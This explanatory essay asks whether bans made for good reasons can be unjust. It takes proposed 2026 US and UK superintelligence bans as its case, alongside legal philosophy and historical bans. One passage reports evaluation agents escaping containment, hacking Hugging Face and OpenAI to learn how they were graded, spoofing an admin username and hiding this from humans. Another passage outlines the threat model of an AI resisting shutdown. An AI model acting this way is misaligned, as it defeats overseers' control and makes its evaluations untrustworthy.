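# Can a law made for good reasons be unjust? Judging bans on advanced artificial intelligence

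## The question and the bans that raise it

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills to make building it a crime. They fear that such a system would escape human control and that a great many people, perhaps everyone, would die as a result.

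Suppose one of these bills becomes law. A researcher knows the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous but thinks they are weak, and continues a project that the law forbids. The project has harmed nobody. The researcher is arrested, convicted and sent to prison for years. The legislators wanted to save lives, and they may have been right about the danger. Can their law still be unjust?

Supporters of a ban usually answer by describing the danger, and opponents by playing it down. The size of the danger matters a great deal, but it cannot alone settle whether a ban is just, because a legislature can be right that a technology might kill millions and still write a law so vague that nobody can tell what it forbids.

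### Why some people expect catastrophe and others do not

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument for the danger its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its defenders now tend to put it this way. Developers train an AI system rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet check reliably what aims the training has produced. Most aims are easier to reach with more money and computing power, and very hard to reach if the system is switched off. A system that plans well will therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its aims. If it also plans far better than people do, they will not be able to stop it, and they might die or live on with no real say over their future.

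The programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out to rebut Bostrom in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He summarised the feared outcome as a machine that would pursue its own goals by manipulating humans, or would use their bodies as raw material. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, described the threat to Parliament in political terms. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to improve and copy itself.

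Many of those worried about advanced AI think time is short because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. There is some evidence of an early form of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the American bill. Faster progress on well-specified tasks is still some way from a runaway process, though nobody knows how far.

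Some critics think the danger is remote. Cegłowski's talk begins with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, which should make us less confident in both predictions of doom and reassurances.

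More recent doubts come from people who work with AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work "in and day out" and sees nothing like the predicted transformation. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who expects superintelligence by 2030, partly agrees, saying that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentions another objection, that talk of apocalypse is a kind of hype for the AI industry and draws attention away from harms on a human scale.

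Other people take the danger seriously but think governments can manage it without a ban, which is roughly the British government's position. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but accepted that ministers must take the possibility seriously. By September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now Minister for AI, was reporting faster progress than in that answer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also presented AI as a source of growth and medical breakthroughs that Britain should seize. Anyone judging the bills therefore has to separate disagreement about the danger from disagreement about the ban.

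### What it means for a law to be unjust

Several terms in this debate are easily mistaken for synonyms. A *law* is a rule that a state makes and backs with penalties. It has *legal validity* if lawmakers followed the legal system's rules for making it, whatever its merits. *Legitimacy* is the lawmaker's right to impose the rule on the people it binds. *Justice* means giving people what they are due, and an *unjust law* is a valid law that wrongs people through its purpose, its maker, its form or the burdens it places on them. *Proportionality* is a test for laws that restrict freedom. The restriction must have a proper aim, achieve it, go no further than needed and do less harm than good.

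After a wildfire kills two people in the next valley, a town might ban all outdoor fires during a dry summer and fine anyone who lights one. The town would have a very good reason for the ban.

The rule is not valid law, however wise, if the mayor pinned it to the town hall door without the council vote that the town's charter requires. Suppose instead that the council did vote, and that the county has lawfully given the council power over some farms outside the town. The rule then binds farmers who cannot vote in town elections. They can accept that the rule is valid and still ask what right the council has to rule them, which is a question about legitimacy.

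Whether the ban is proportionate depends on other facts. If the council keeps it in force through a wet winter, or if permits for windless days would prevent nearly as many wildfires, the council has gone further than it needed to. The council may also have exempted the landowners whose stubble burning started most of the earlier fires, leaving the burden on families who cook outdoors because they have no kitchen. Those families would have grounds to call the ban unjust even if it worked perfectly.

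The ideas overlap, since a law that fails on legitimacy or proportionality may be unjust for that reason. It is still useful to separate them because each problem needs a different fix. The mayor needs a vote, the farmers need a say, and the families need the council to drop the exemption. All of these fixes are compatible with concern about wildfires.

In this report, a *ban* is a law that forbids developing or running a class of AI systems, with penalties. A *pause* is a ban that its makers intend to end, either on a set date or when a stated condition is met.

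### From a magazine article to two bills

The demand for a legal halt predates the bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, replied in *TIME* that this asked for far too little. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. States would have to be ready to use force to uphold the halt. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from private violence because it would follow published rules.

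In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition concerns legitimacy rather than danger. Even if scientists came to think superintelligence safe, its makers would have to wait until the public agreed. In the terms above, this is a pause, though possibly a very long one. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether either condition held, which a statute would have to do.

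In July 2026, supporters of a ban gained a new example to cite. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and had meant to keep them off the internet. More than a thousand of them got around the restrictions and exchanged messages on a shared board. Many then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) based the case for a halt on this episode. According to the senator, the agents broke in to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them and then hacked OpenAI itself, and none of them told a human.

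How much the incident proves is less clear. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. Moody does not dismiss the events, however, and counts three major escapes from containment. In one, agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator's username by replacing one letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about that escape for many months before disclosing it. Narayan's statement describes a pattern in which operators set a task, left the agent to work for hours or days, and did not foresee how it would proceed. None of these agents was superintelligent, so their conduct is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, but it is much better evidence that leading developers cannot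 always contain the systems they already have.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The two unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, and pause advanced AI development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules.

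Support was mixed even among people who share the worry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The same week, President Trump described AI as a race that America was winning. He also proposed calling AI in general "superintelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. An American official who uses the word may therefore now mean any AI.

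Sobel had acted first in Parliament, introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. ControlAI, a campaign group, had drafted this one. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists as its first purpose the "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support three days after Sobel introduced the bill. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement.

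The UK government had already refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI. It said a ban was not the "right approach" (quoted in Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), although ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

Some legislators in Washington have also since looked for something narrower. At the end of September Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would forbid self-improving AI temporarily, until federal safeguards exist, and it too would carry criminal penalties. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. That bill would cover less but affect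 laboratories sooner, because they already use AI to speed up their research, whereas superintelligence does not exist. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the broad bill, according to Reason.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill is law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, judged in September that the American one, S. 5493 in the Senate, was unlikely to get far against a Republican majority in Congress and an administration that favours AI development. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again.

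Sanders has kept pressing the issue. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, previewed a Senate speech in the first week of December. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that in the speech Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced and said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." The declaration has no legal force, since a senator cannot declare a national emergency by giving a speech. But the public may be closer to Sanders than Congress is. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The question was about the risk, however, and people who see one may still not want to imprison anybody over it.

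The British bill faces a procedural obstacle instead. The Commons set its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills that begin under the Ten Minute Rule come late on the agenda on such Fridays, and once the time for debate has run out, a single MP can block one by calling "object". Such bills very rarely become law without government support. Other MPs have continued to raise the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced one such effort in October by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who wanted limits on superintelligent AI and an international agreement. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported Lake's plans for a debate in November.

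## Why a good purpose does not make a law just

Few people doubt that Sanders, Sobel and their supporters want to save lives. But for Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of just law is still a common starting point, a good purpose is only one of three conditions for a just law. In *The Force of Human Law*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that a law must serve the common good rather than the lawmaker's own greed or glory (its end), the lawmaker must have the power to make it (its author), and it must share its burdens fairly among the people it binds (its form). A law that fails any one of these conditions is unjust. Aquinas holds that unequal burdens make a law unjust "even if those burdens are ordered toward the common good".

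Aquinas asks for a law's burdens to be *proportionately* equal, which does not mean the same for everyone, and he accepts that a community may impose a loss on one part to save the whole. Under a ban on superintelligence, AI researchers would lose their projects and bakers would lose nothing, but that alone would not make the ban unjust. It could be unjust if two laboratories were doing the same dangerous work and the law closed only one of them. Aquinas is concerned here only with how a law distributes burdens among people, so this is not the modern test of proportionality.

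Aquinas is less clear about whether a law's end is what its makers want or what it actually does. His example of a bad end, the greedy or vain lawmaker, suggests the former. But later in the same text he writes that a law has its force because it serves people's welfare, and that it loses its power to bind to the extent that it fails to do so. On that stricter reading, a ban on superintelligence that merely drove the laboratories to a country without safety rules and left everyone in more danger would fail on its end as well, even if its sponsors were sincere.

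Aquinas also thought human law should forbid only the more serious wrongs, chiefly those that harm others, and only where most people can comply. He warned that people who cannot bear a stricter rule come to despise it and do worse things than it forbade. Most people can easily refrain from building a superintelligence. A bill might also forbid steps towards one, and how easily people can refrain from those depends on the bill's wording.

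Aquinas believed that just laws bind the conscience because they derive from God's eternal law, but the three conditions can be applied without that belief. The families who cook outdoors in the town with the fire ban can object to the law's form without appealing to theology. For the AI bills, the conditions raise three separate questions: whether a ban would prevent a catastrophe, whether Congress or Parliament may impose it on everyone it affects, and who would bear its burdens.

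### One law, several verdicts

Aquinas gives a good test case in which a besieged city has a law that its gates must stay shut. The law is useful on most days, but one evening the enemy chases some of the city's most important defenders up to the wall, and keeping the gates shut would be a disaster.

Suppose also that the city council passed the law to keep people alive, and that the city has not fallen. But several hundred people live in huts outside the wall, and they have no vote for the council. Raiders come at night, and every week some of the hut dwellers die in front of the shut gate. The council never wanted these deaths. It could have brought the hut dwellers inside each evening at little risk, but nobody thought of it. The city hangs anyone who opens a gate after dark, whatever the reason.

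This law has a good end, but it fails Aquinas's condition on form because one small group bears nearly all of the burden. It is therefore unjust, whether or not the council has authority over people who cannot vote for it.

The best-known saying on the subject is that an unjust law is no law at all. Augustine put it more cautiously in *De libero arbitrio*, a late fourth-century dialogue on free will: a law that is not just "does not seem to me to be a law". He was discussing laws made to protect people, such as one that lets a traveller kill a robber in self-defence, and asking whether anyone would dare to call them unjust. Evodius, his partner in the dialogue, defends these laws because they allow a smaller wrong to prevent a greater one.

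The council could borrow that defence and argue that some deaths at the gate are a smaller evil than the fall of the city. But that argument depends on consequences, and the council's good intentions do not strengthen it. It also fails because the council could have prevented both the deaths and the fall of the city. Evodius then imagines a tyrant who outlaws the abduction of women in return for a bribe, and still considers the law good. His example suggests that a lawmaker's motive does not determine whether a law is good, so it is hard to see how a kind motive could repair a bad one.

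In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) defended legal positivism, which separates what the law is from what it ought to be. He thought it unhelpful to deny that bad laws are laws, and wrote that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed". The gate law may be valid, but a sentry still has to decide whether to obey it.

Hart quotes his predecessor John Austin, who imagined a sovereign making a harmless or even beneficial act punishable by death. If the offender objects that the law is contrary to the law of God, Austin wrote, the court will hang him anyway. Similarly, a researcher on trial for a forbidden AI project that had harmed nobody might be right that the ban is unjust and still have no legal defence. Austin nonetheless believed that people have a moral duty to resist laws that are wicked enough.

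According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, Augustine's saying that an unjust law is no law means essentially the same as Hart's formula. It resembles calling an invalid argument "no argument" while knowing that it is still an argument of a sort. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a different complaint in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He criticised Hart for ignoring an internal "morality of order" that all lawmaking requires, which bears on whether people can know what a law forbids.

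After the Second World War, German courts tried people who had used the Nazi justice system against their neighbours. One was Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who had reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer. A court of the Third Reich had sentenced the merchant to death, and he had been executed. Such trials gave the German jurist Gustav Radbruch an urgent reason to ask when a statute stops being law. His *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946) proposed an answer that lawyers now call Radbruch's formula.

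Radbruch's formula has two parts. Under the first, a properly enacted statute normally prevails even when it is unjust and does the public no good, because people need the law to be certain, but it must give way if its conflict with justice reaches an "intolerable degree". Under the second, a statute is not law at all if its makers did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice. Radbruch had lived under a regime that justified its laws by their benefit to the people, and he ranked public benefit below both justice and legal certainty.

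The gate law passes the part of Radbruch's test about attempting justice, because the council overlooked the hut dwellers rather than setting out to treat them as worth less. Purpose matters here, since an honest attempt at justice keeps a bad statute from being no law at all. The statute can still be what Radbruch called "flawed law", and whether it must give way depends on how unjust it is. Radbruch admitted that he could not draw that line sharply, but weekly deaths that the council could easily have prevented may well put the gate law past it.

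The penalty is harder to defend. Radbruch's examples of lawlessness included Nazi provisions meant to intimidate people by threatening the same punishment for the slightest crimes as for the most serious. The gate law likewise prescribes hanging for both a sentry who lets in a child and a traitor who lets in an army.

Hart dismissed Radbruch's case as a passionate appeal, without detailed reasoning, from a positivist whom the Nazi years had converted. Vinx (2025), in *Radbruch's Legal Philosophy*, disputes this and traces the formula to a textbook that Radbruch published in 1914. According to Vinx, Radbruch changed his mind about who may apply such a standard. In 1914 he thought that citizens could, in extreme cases, deny that an unjust statute bound them, but that judges still had to apply it. After Nazism he wanted the legal profession to be able to resist as well, though he would have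 left the power to invalidate statutes to a higher court or the legislature.

Hart's other objection to the formula was that it hides hard choices. He describes a woman who denounced her husband to the Nazi authorities in 1944 to get rid of him. A West German court later convicted her by treating the Nazi statute she relied on as void. Hart would have preferred an openly retrospective law, because its makers would have had to admit that they were sacrificing one principle to uphold another. The same point applies to well-meant laws. If a council admits that its law is unfair to the hut dwellers but thinks the city needs it, everyone can see that unfairness. The council stops considering the unfairness at all if it thinks its good purpose makes the law just.

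In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King (1963) offered tests of whether a law is just that people can apply without knowing what the lawmakers intended. He argued that a law is unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it but does not obey it itself. It is also unjust if it falls on a minority that had no part in making it because the state denied them the vote. Officials can also apply a just law unjustly. King's example was his own arrest for parading without a permit. He saw nothing wrong with requiring permits, but Birmingham was using the requirement to maintain segregation and stop peaceful protest.

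The hut dwellers had no vote, so by King's standard the gate law is unjust whatever the council intended. It is harder to say whether the councillors follow their own law. It shuts the gate to them too, but they sleep inside the wall, so a rule that formally binds everyone may place no burden on them. If the captain of the guard quietly opens the gate for friends, the law is also unjust in its application. A government that jailed private AI researchers while its own military laboratories continued the same work would have a similar problem.

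None of these writers lets a good purpose excuse what a law does when it is enforced, though Aquinas and Radbruch give purpose the largest role. Aquinas requires a law to serve a good end, and Radbruch lets an honest attempt at justice protect a statute's validity. Hart holds that a good purpose cannot make a rule law or settle whether anyone should obey it, and King's tests do not depend on purpose.

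### What lawmakers knew and what they learned

The council was careless. It is harder to judge a law whose makers took every care and were wrong.

Suppose a company develops a heart drug and tries it on 2,000 patients. Ten of them die of liver failure, and nobody in the comparison group does. If the drug went on sale, about 200,000 people a year would take it, and it would save about 400 of them from fatal heart attacks. But at the rate in the trial, about 1,000 would die of liver failure. The legislature bans the drug, with prison for doctors who supply it. On the evidence, the ban prevents a net 600 deaths a year, and it would be hard to blame anyone for voting for it.

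Three years later, chemists examine the leftover pills and find that all ten patients took pills from one contaminated batch. The drug itself does not harm the liver. The ban has prevented no deaths, and about 1,200 people whom the drug would have saved have died. A doctor who never believed that the drug caused liver damage is in prison for supplying it.

Whether the legislators were justified depends on what they could reasonably believe when they voted, since nobody can act on evidence that does not exist yet. If they had banned the drug because they sincerely believed a fortune-teller's warning, they would have acted badly even if the drug had turned out to be deadly. But the facts determine whether the ban did harm, however careful the legislators were.

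The ban was a just law for those three years if we judge it by what its makers reasonably believed, provided that they had the authority to pass it and distributed its burdens fairly. Judged by the facts that emerged later, it denied sick people medicine and imprisoned a doctor for no benefit. Reasonable belief is the better standard for deciding whether the legislators did wrong, and it is the only one they could have used at the time. But the later facts matter for what they should do now. There is a strong case for releasing the doctor, even if no legislator was wrong to vote for the ban.

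The legislators may fairly take a few weeks to confirm the chemists' report, but if they then keep the ban, they are accepting 400 deaths a year in order to prevent none. The law's text and its preamble about saving lives are unchanged, but the legislators no longer hold the belief that justified the ban. If they are keeping it to avoid embarrassment, its purpose is now unjust too, because it burdens sick people to protect the lawmakers' reputation. They would be nearly as much at fault if they had refused to let anyone examine the pills, because they would have chosen not to find out.

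A law can be just when legislators make it and still need changing when conditions change, so repealing the ban would not show that it had been unjust all along. Augustine describes a public-spirited people who may justly elect their own officials. If they later begin to sell their votes and put criminals in power, he thinks that an honest man with enough influence may justly take the elections away. The two laws contradict each other, yet he calls neither unjust. Few democrats today would accept the example, but the principle behind it is sound.

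It is reasonable to ban superintelligence on weaker evidence than a drug, because a legislature that wrongly allows a drug can withdraw it after the first deaths, whereas nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. However, a mistaken ban on superintelligence would also be harder to detect. Chemists could examine the pills, but if a ban on superintelligence succeeds, nobody builds the system, and the world may look much the same whether or not the ban prevented a catastrophe. Legislators could wait indefinitely for proof that they had been wrong, and the ban might outlaw some of the research that could supply it. Anyone judging such a ban therefore has to consider how carefully legislators weighed the evidence when they passed it, and whether they continue to do so.

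### What a good purpose does change

Defenders of a well-meant law can accept all this and still insist that purpose matters a great deal. Two councils might shut the same gate, one to keep out the enemy and the other to kill the hut dwellers. The same people die in both cases, but the second council has murdered them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference between intended and merely foreseen effects as morally real, with different standards for each.

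Radbruch likewise separated the question of whether a statute was law from the guilt of the people who applied it. He doubted that judges trained to recognise only enacted law could have intended to pervert the law, even when they applied statutes that were not law. Vinx calls this leniency irritating, and it is generous to judges who sent people to their deaths. The distinction is still useful for judging an AI ban, which can be unjust even if its sponsors are blameless.

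Purpose also helps people to interpret a law. When the enemy is chasing the city's defenders, Aquinas thinks the gate should be opened even though the law requires it to stay shut, because the lawmaker meant to preserve the city and could not foresee every case. But he lets people depart from the wording on their own authority only when following it would do obvious harm and the danger is too sudden to ask whoever is in charge. A laboratory that spent several months convincing itself that its system would make the world safer could not use this argument to break an AI ban, because it had plenty of time to ask.

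An appeal to purpose can widen a ban as well as narrow it. A judge who thought only about preventing catastrophe might stretch a ban on superintelligence to cover almost any ambitious AI research. Hart mentions a case about whether a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines applied to an aeroplane. A judge who cared only about stopping thieves would have convicted. But Hart also describes the view that it is fairer to read a criminal statute as an ordinary person would, even at the expense of other values, and people facing 20 years in prison have good reason to prefer that approach.

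The best argument that purpose matters concerns the respect people owe to a law they think is mistaken. People disagree, often reasonably, about how dangerous AI is, and a country cannot follow everyone's opinion at once, so somebody has to settle the matter. On Radbruch's view, as Vinx explains it, this is why a law can bind people who think it wrong. Lawmakers therefore have considerable leeway to make binding mistakes, but only if they are credibly trying to realise some defensible idea of a good society through general rules that treat equals equally. A researcher who finds the arguments for catastrophe weak may thus owe obedience to a ban whose makers weighed those arguments honestly and came to a different view. The researcher would owe much less to legislators who did not believe in the danger and wanted to protect a favoured company from competition.

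Aquinas allows that people may sometimes have to put up with an unjust law to avoid scandal or unrest, but that doesn't make the law more just. The argument from honest disagreement doesn't help the council much against the hut dwellers either, because they may agree with everything the council says about the enemy and still object that it left them outside.

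## What earlier bans with good purposes did

The gate law and the ban on the heart drug were invented to suit the argument, and real bans are messier. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and in 1986 it set exceptionally harsh sentences for crack cocaine. During the Second World War it barred Japanese Americans from the West Coast and locked them up, and until 2000 it tightly restricted the export of encryption software. Since 1970 an international treaty has forbidden most countries to build nuclear weapons. In all five cases lawmakers could point to a danger that most people would want to prevent.

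Five famous cases are useful for showing how a well-meant ban goes wrong and whether anybody could have noticed in time. They cannot show how often such bans go wrong, because people remember Prohibition for the trouble it caused, while hardly anyone thinks about the successful bans on leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

### Prohibition

Campaigners blamed the saloon for drunkenness, poverty and domestic violence, and they won over most of the country. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the "manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors", and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Congress supplied the details in the Volstead Act, which, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes*, set a limit of 0.5% alcohol but left drinking legal. A first offender faced up to six months in prison and a $1,000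 fine.

People did drink less under Prohibition, especially at first. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from deaths, arrests and admissions to mental hospitals. By their estimate, it fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then recovered to 60 or 70% within several years. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) describes Americans as drinking more every year of the ban, which is consistent with a recovery from that low starting point.

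In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) compare Prohibition to a tax because it made alcohol at least five times as expensive. In 1934, the first year after repeal, recorded consumption per head was still only 37% of its 1910 peak. The Depression probably explains part of the drop, and the records may have missed liquor people still bought from bootleggers.

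The fall in drinking saved lives. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) found that after repeal, infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7% in neighboring dry counties. Its estimates imply that repeal may have led to almost 27,000 infant deaths.

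But the ban also killed people. Factories still needed industrial alcohol, and the Treasury made distillers add poison to it to stop people drinking it. Bootleggers stole it, hired chemists to take most of the poison out and sold the result. The Treasury then ordered distillers to add more wood alcohol, which can blind or kill and is very hard to remove. *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* (Ravenna, 2025) describes the argument that followed a wave of poisonings in New York at Christmas 1926. Charles Norris, the city's chief medical examiner, held the government morally responsible, because it knew that people were drinking the poison and kept adding it. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby group for Prohibition, called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide".

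Nobody knows how many people died. History News Network puts the deaths in New York City at 400 in 1926 and 700 in 1927, figures that The Saturday Evening Post presents as if they covered the whole country. The magazine also repeats the usual total of 10,000 deaths by 1933, but says no one seems to know where it came from. Earlier estimates range from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year, according to Jacks and colleagues. They link repeal to 3,277 fewer deaths a year in American cities from accidents other than car crashes, and believe these were mainly poisonings. They still think repeal probably harmed public health in the short run, because infant deaths rose by more.

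Prohibition may have prevented more deaths than it caused, but that does not excuse the poisoning. Although Treasury officials probably did not want to kill anyone, they knew that drinkers were dying and raised the dose to deter drinking, which was not itself a crime.

Poorer drinkers were also in much more danger than rich ones. President Herbert Hoover had appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to study law enforcement. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) notes that wealthy people could generally buy pure liquor, while those with less money risked poisoning. Police found it easier to shut the places where working men drank beer than to stop the rich drinking at home or in their clubs. Workers also resented employers who drank but insisted on keeping alcohol away from their staff.

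As people ignored Prohibition, Congress made it harsher. In 1929 the Senate voted 65 to 18 for a maximum of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, even for a first offence. Time reported that opponents expected fanatical judges to jail schoolboys for carrying hip flasks. Congress tried to prevent this by adding that courts should distinguish casual violations from habitual selling (U.S. Congress, 1929).

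Two years later the Wickersham Commission blamed the new act for "gross inequalities of sentence". Federal courts had so many liquor cases that prosecutors in some cities offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas. In three congested urban districts only about 4 to 6% of convictions led to any imprisonment, compared with 41% in the federal courts as a whole. Punishment therefore depended heavily on where an offender was arrested. Criminal gangs could treat small fines as a business expense, and their profits let them bribe police and politicians on a large scale. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from 5,268 in 1921 to 14,115 in 1930, and liquor offenders made up over a third of those in the five main prisons.

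The commission complained that nobody had thoroughly studied the difficulties of enforcement until so many people were breaking the law that the public thought it futile. It still opposed repeal. The Depression weakened the remaining support for Prohibition, because governments badly needed money and taxes on alcohol had supplied 35% of federal revenue in 1914. On 5 December 1933 the states completed ratification of the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended national Prohibition.

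### The crack cocaine law

Len Bias, a college basketball star, died on 19 June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. Early reports blamed crack, a cheap, smokable form of cocaine. They were wrong, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015), but they helped to alarm Congress, which passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act that October. The act's supporters also had a better reason to worry, because crack was doing terrible damage in some poor neighbourhoods. Several Black members of Congress backed the act.

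The act set minimum sentences based on the weight of the drug. Trafficking in 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack carried at least five years in prison. The ten-year minimum applied to 5 kilograms of powder or 50 grams of crack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*.

Because dealers make crack by cooking powder cocaine with baking soda, this 100-to-1 ratio could punish a street dealer more harshly than his supplier. A supplier who sold 400 grams of powder could avoid the minimum sentence, while a street dealer who turned a little of it into crack got five years. In 1988 Congress added a minimum sentence for first-time possession of crack, the only drug with such a minimum.

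In 2010, 79% of the people whom federal courts sentenced for crack trafficking were Black, and 7% were white. A fair law can fall mainly on one group if its members commit most of the offences, so these figures do not prove that the law was unjust. But nobody could give a good reason for the ratio. From 1995, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, argued that the penalties were too harsh for the difference in harm between crack and powder, and found that they applied most often to low-level offenders. Aquinas would have said that the law had a good end but a bad form.

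The Commission voted in 1995 to treat the two drugs equally, but Congress rejected the change before it took effect and asked for another study. The Commission sent Congress three more reports over the next 12 years. In 2010 Congress raised the thresholds for crack to 28 and 280 grams, which left a ratio of about 18 to 1. It also abolished the minimum sentence for simple possession.

Federal courts sentenced 4,730 crack offenders in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014, and crack use continued to decline. Both declines began before the reform, so it doesn't fully explain them, but the lighter penalties did not reverse them. Hunt, Maass and Kostyshak (2018) found that offenders released early because of the change were no more likely to reoffend than those who had served their full sentences. The extra years kept people in prison longer but apparently did not change their behavior after release. By fiscal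 year 2025, crack accounted for only 472 of 16,144 federal drug trafficking cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Drug Offenses Section*. That year, 73% of crack trafficking offenders were Black, according to the Commission's *Crack Cocaine Trafficking*.

### The internment of Japanese Americans

The wartime internment was based on almost nothing its victims had done. Gale's *Personal Justice Denied* dates it to 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. To prevent espionage and sabotage, the order let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. It did not mention Japanese Americans, but the army used it to clear them from the West Coast, and Congress made disobedience a crime. Over the next six months officials forced 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps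 without due process, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. Nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens.

General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, argued that the absence of sabotage was a disturbing sign that sabotage was coming. By that reasoning, no evidence could have counted in the prisoners' favour. Hawaii was a good comparison because it was closer to the fighting and had more residents of Japanese descent than the West Coast. The authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of these residents, and the feared sabotage never came.

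Fred Korematsu, a welder from California, refused to leave and was convicted. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, largely because the majority deferred to the army's judgement of the danger. The army had announced the end of the exclusion the day before. Almost 40 years later a federal judge threw out the conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court.

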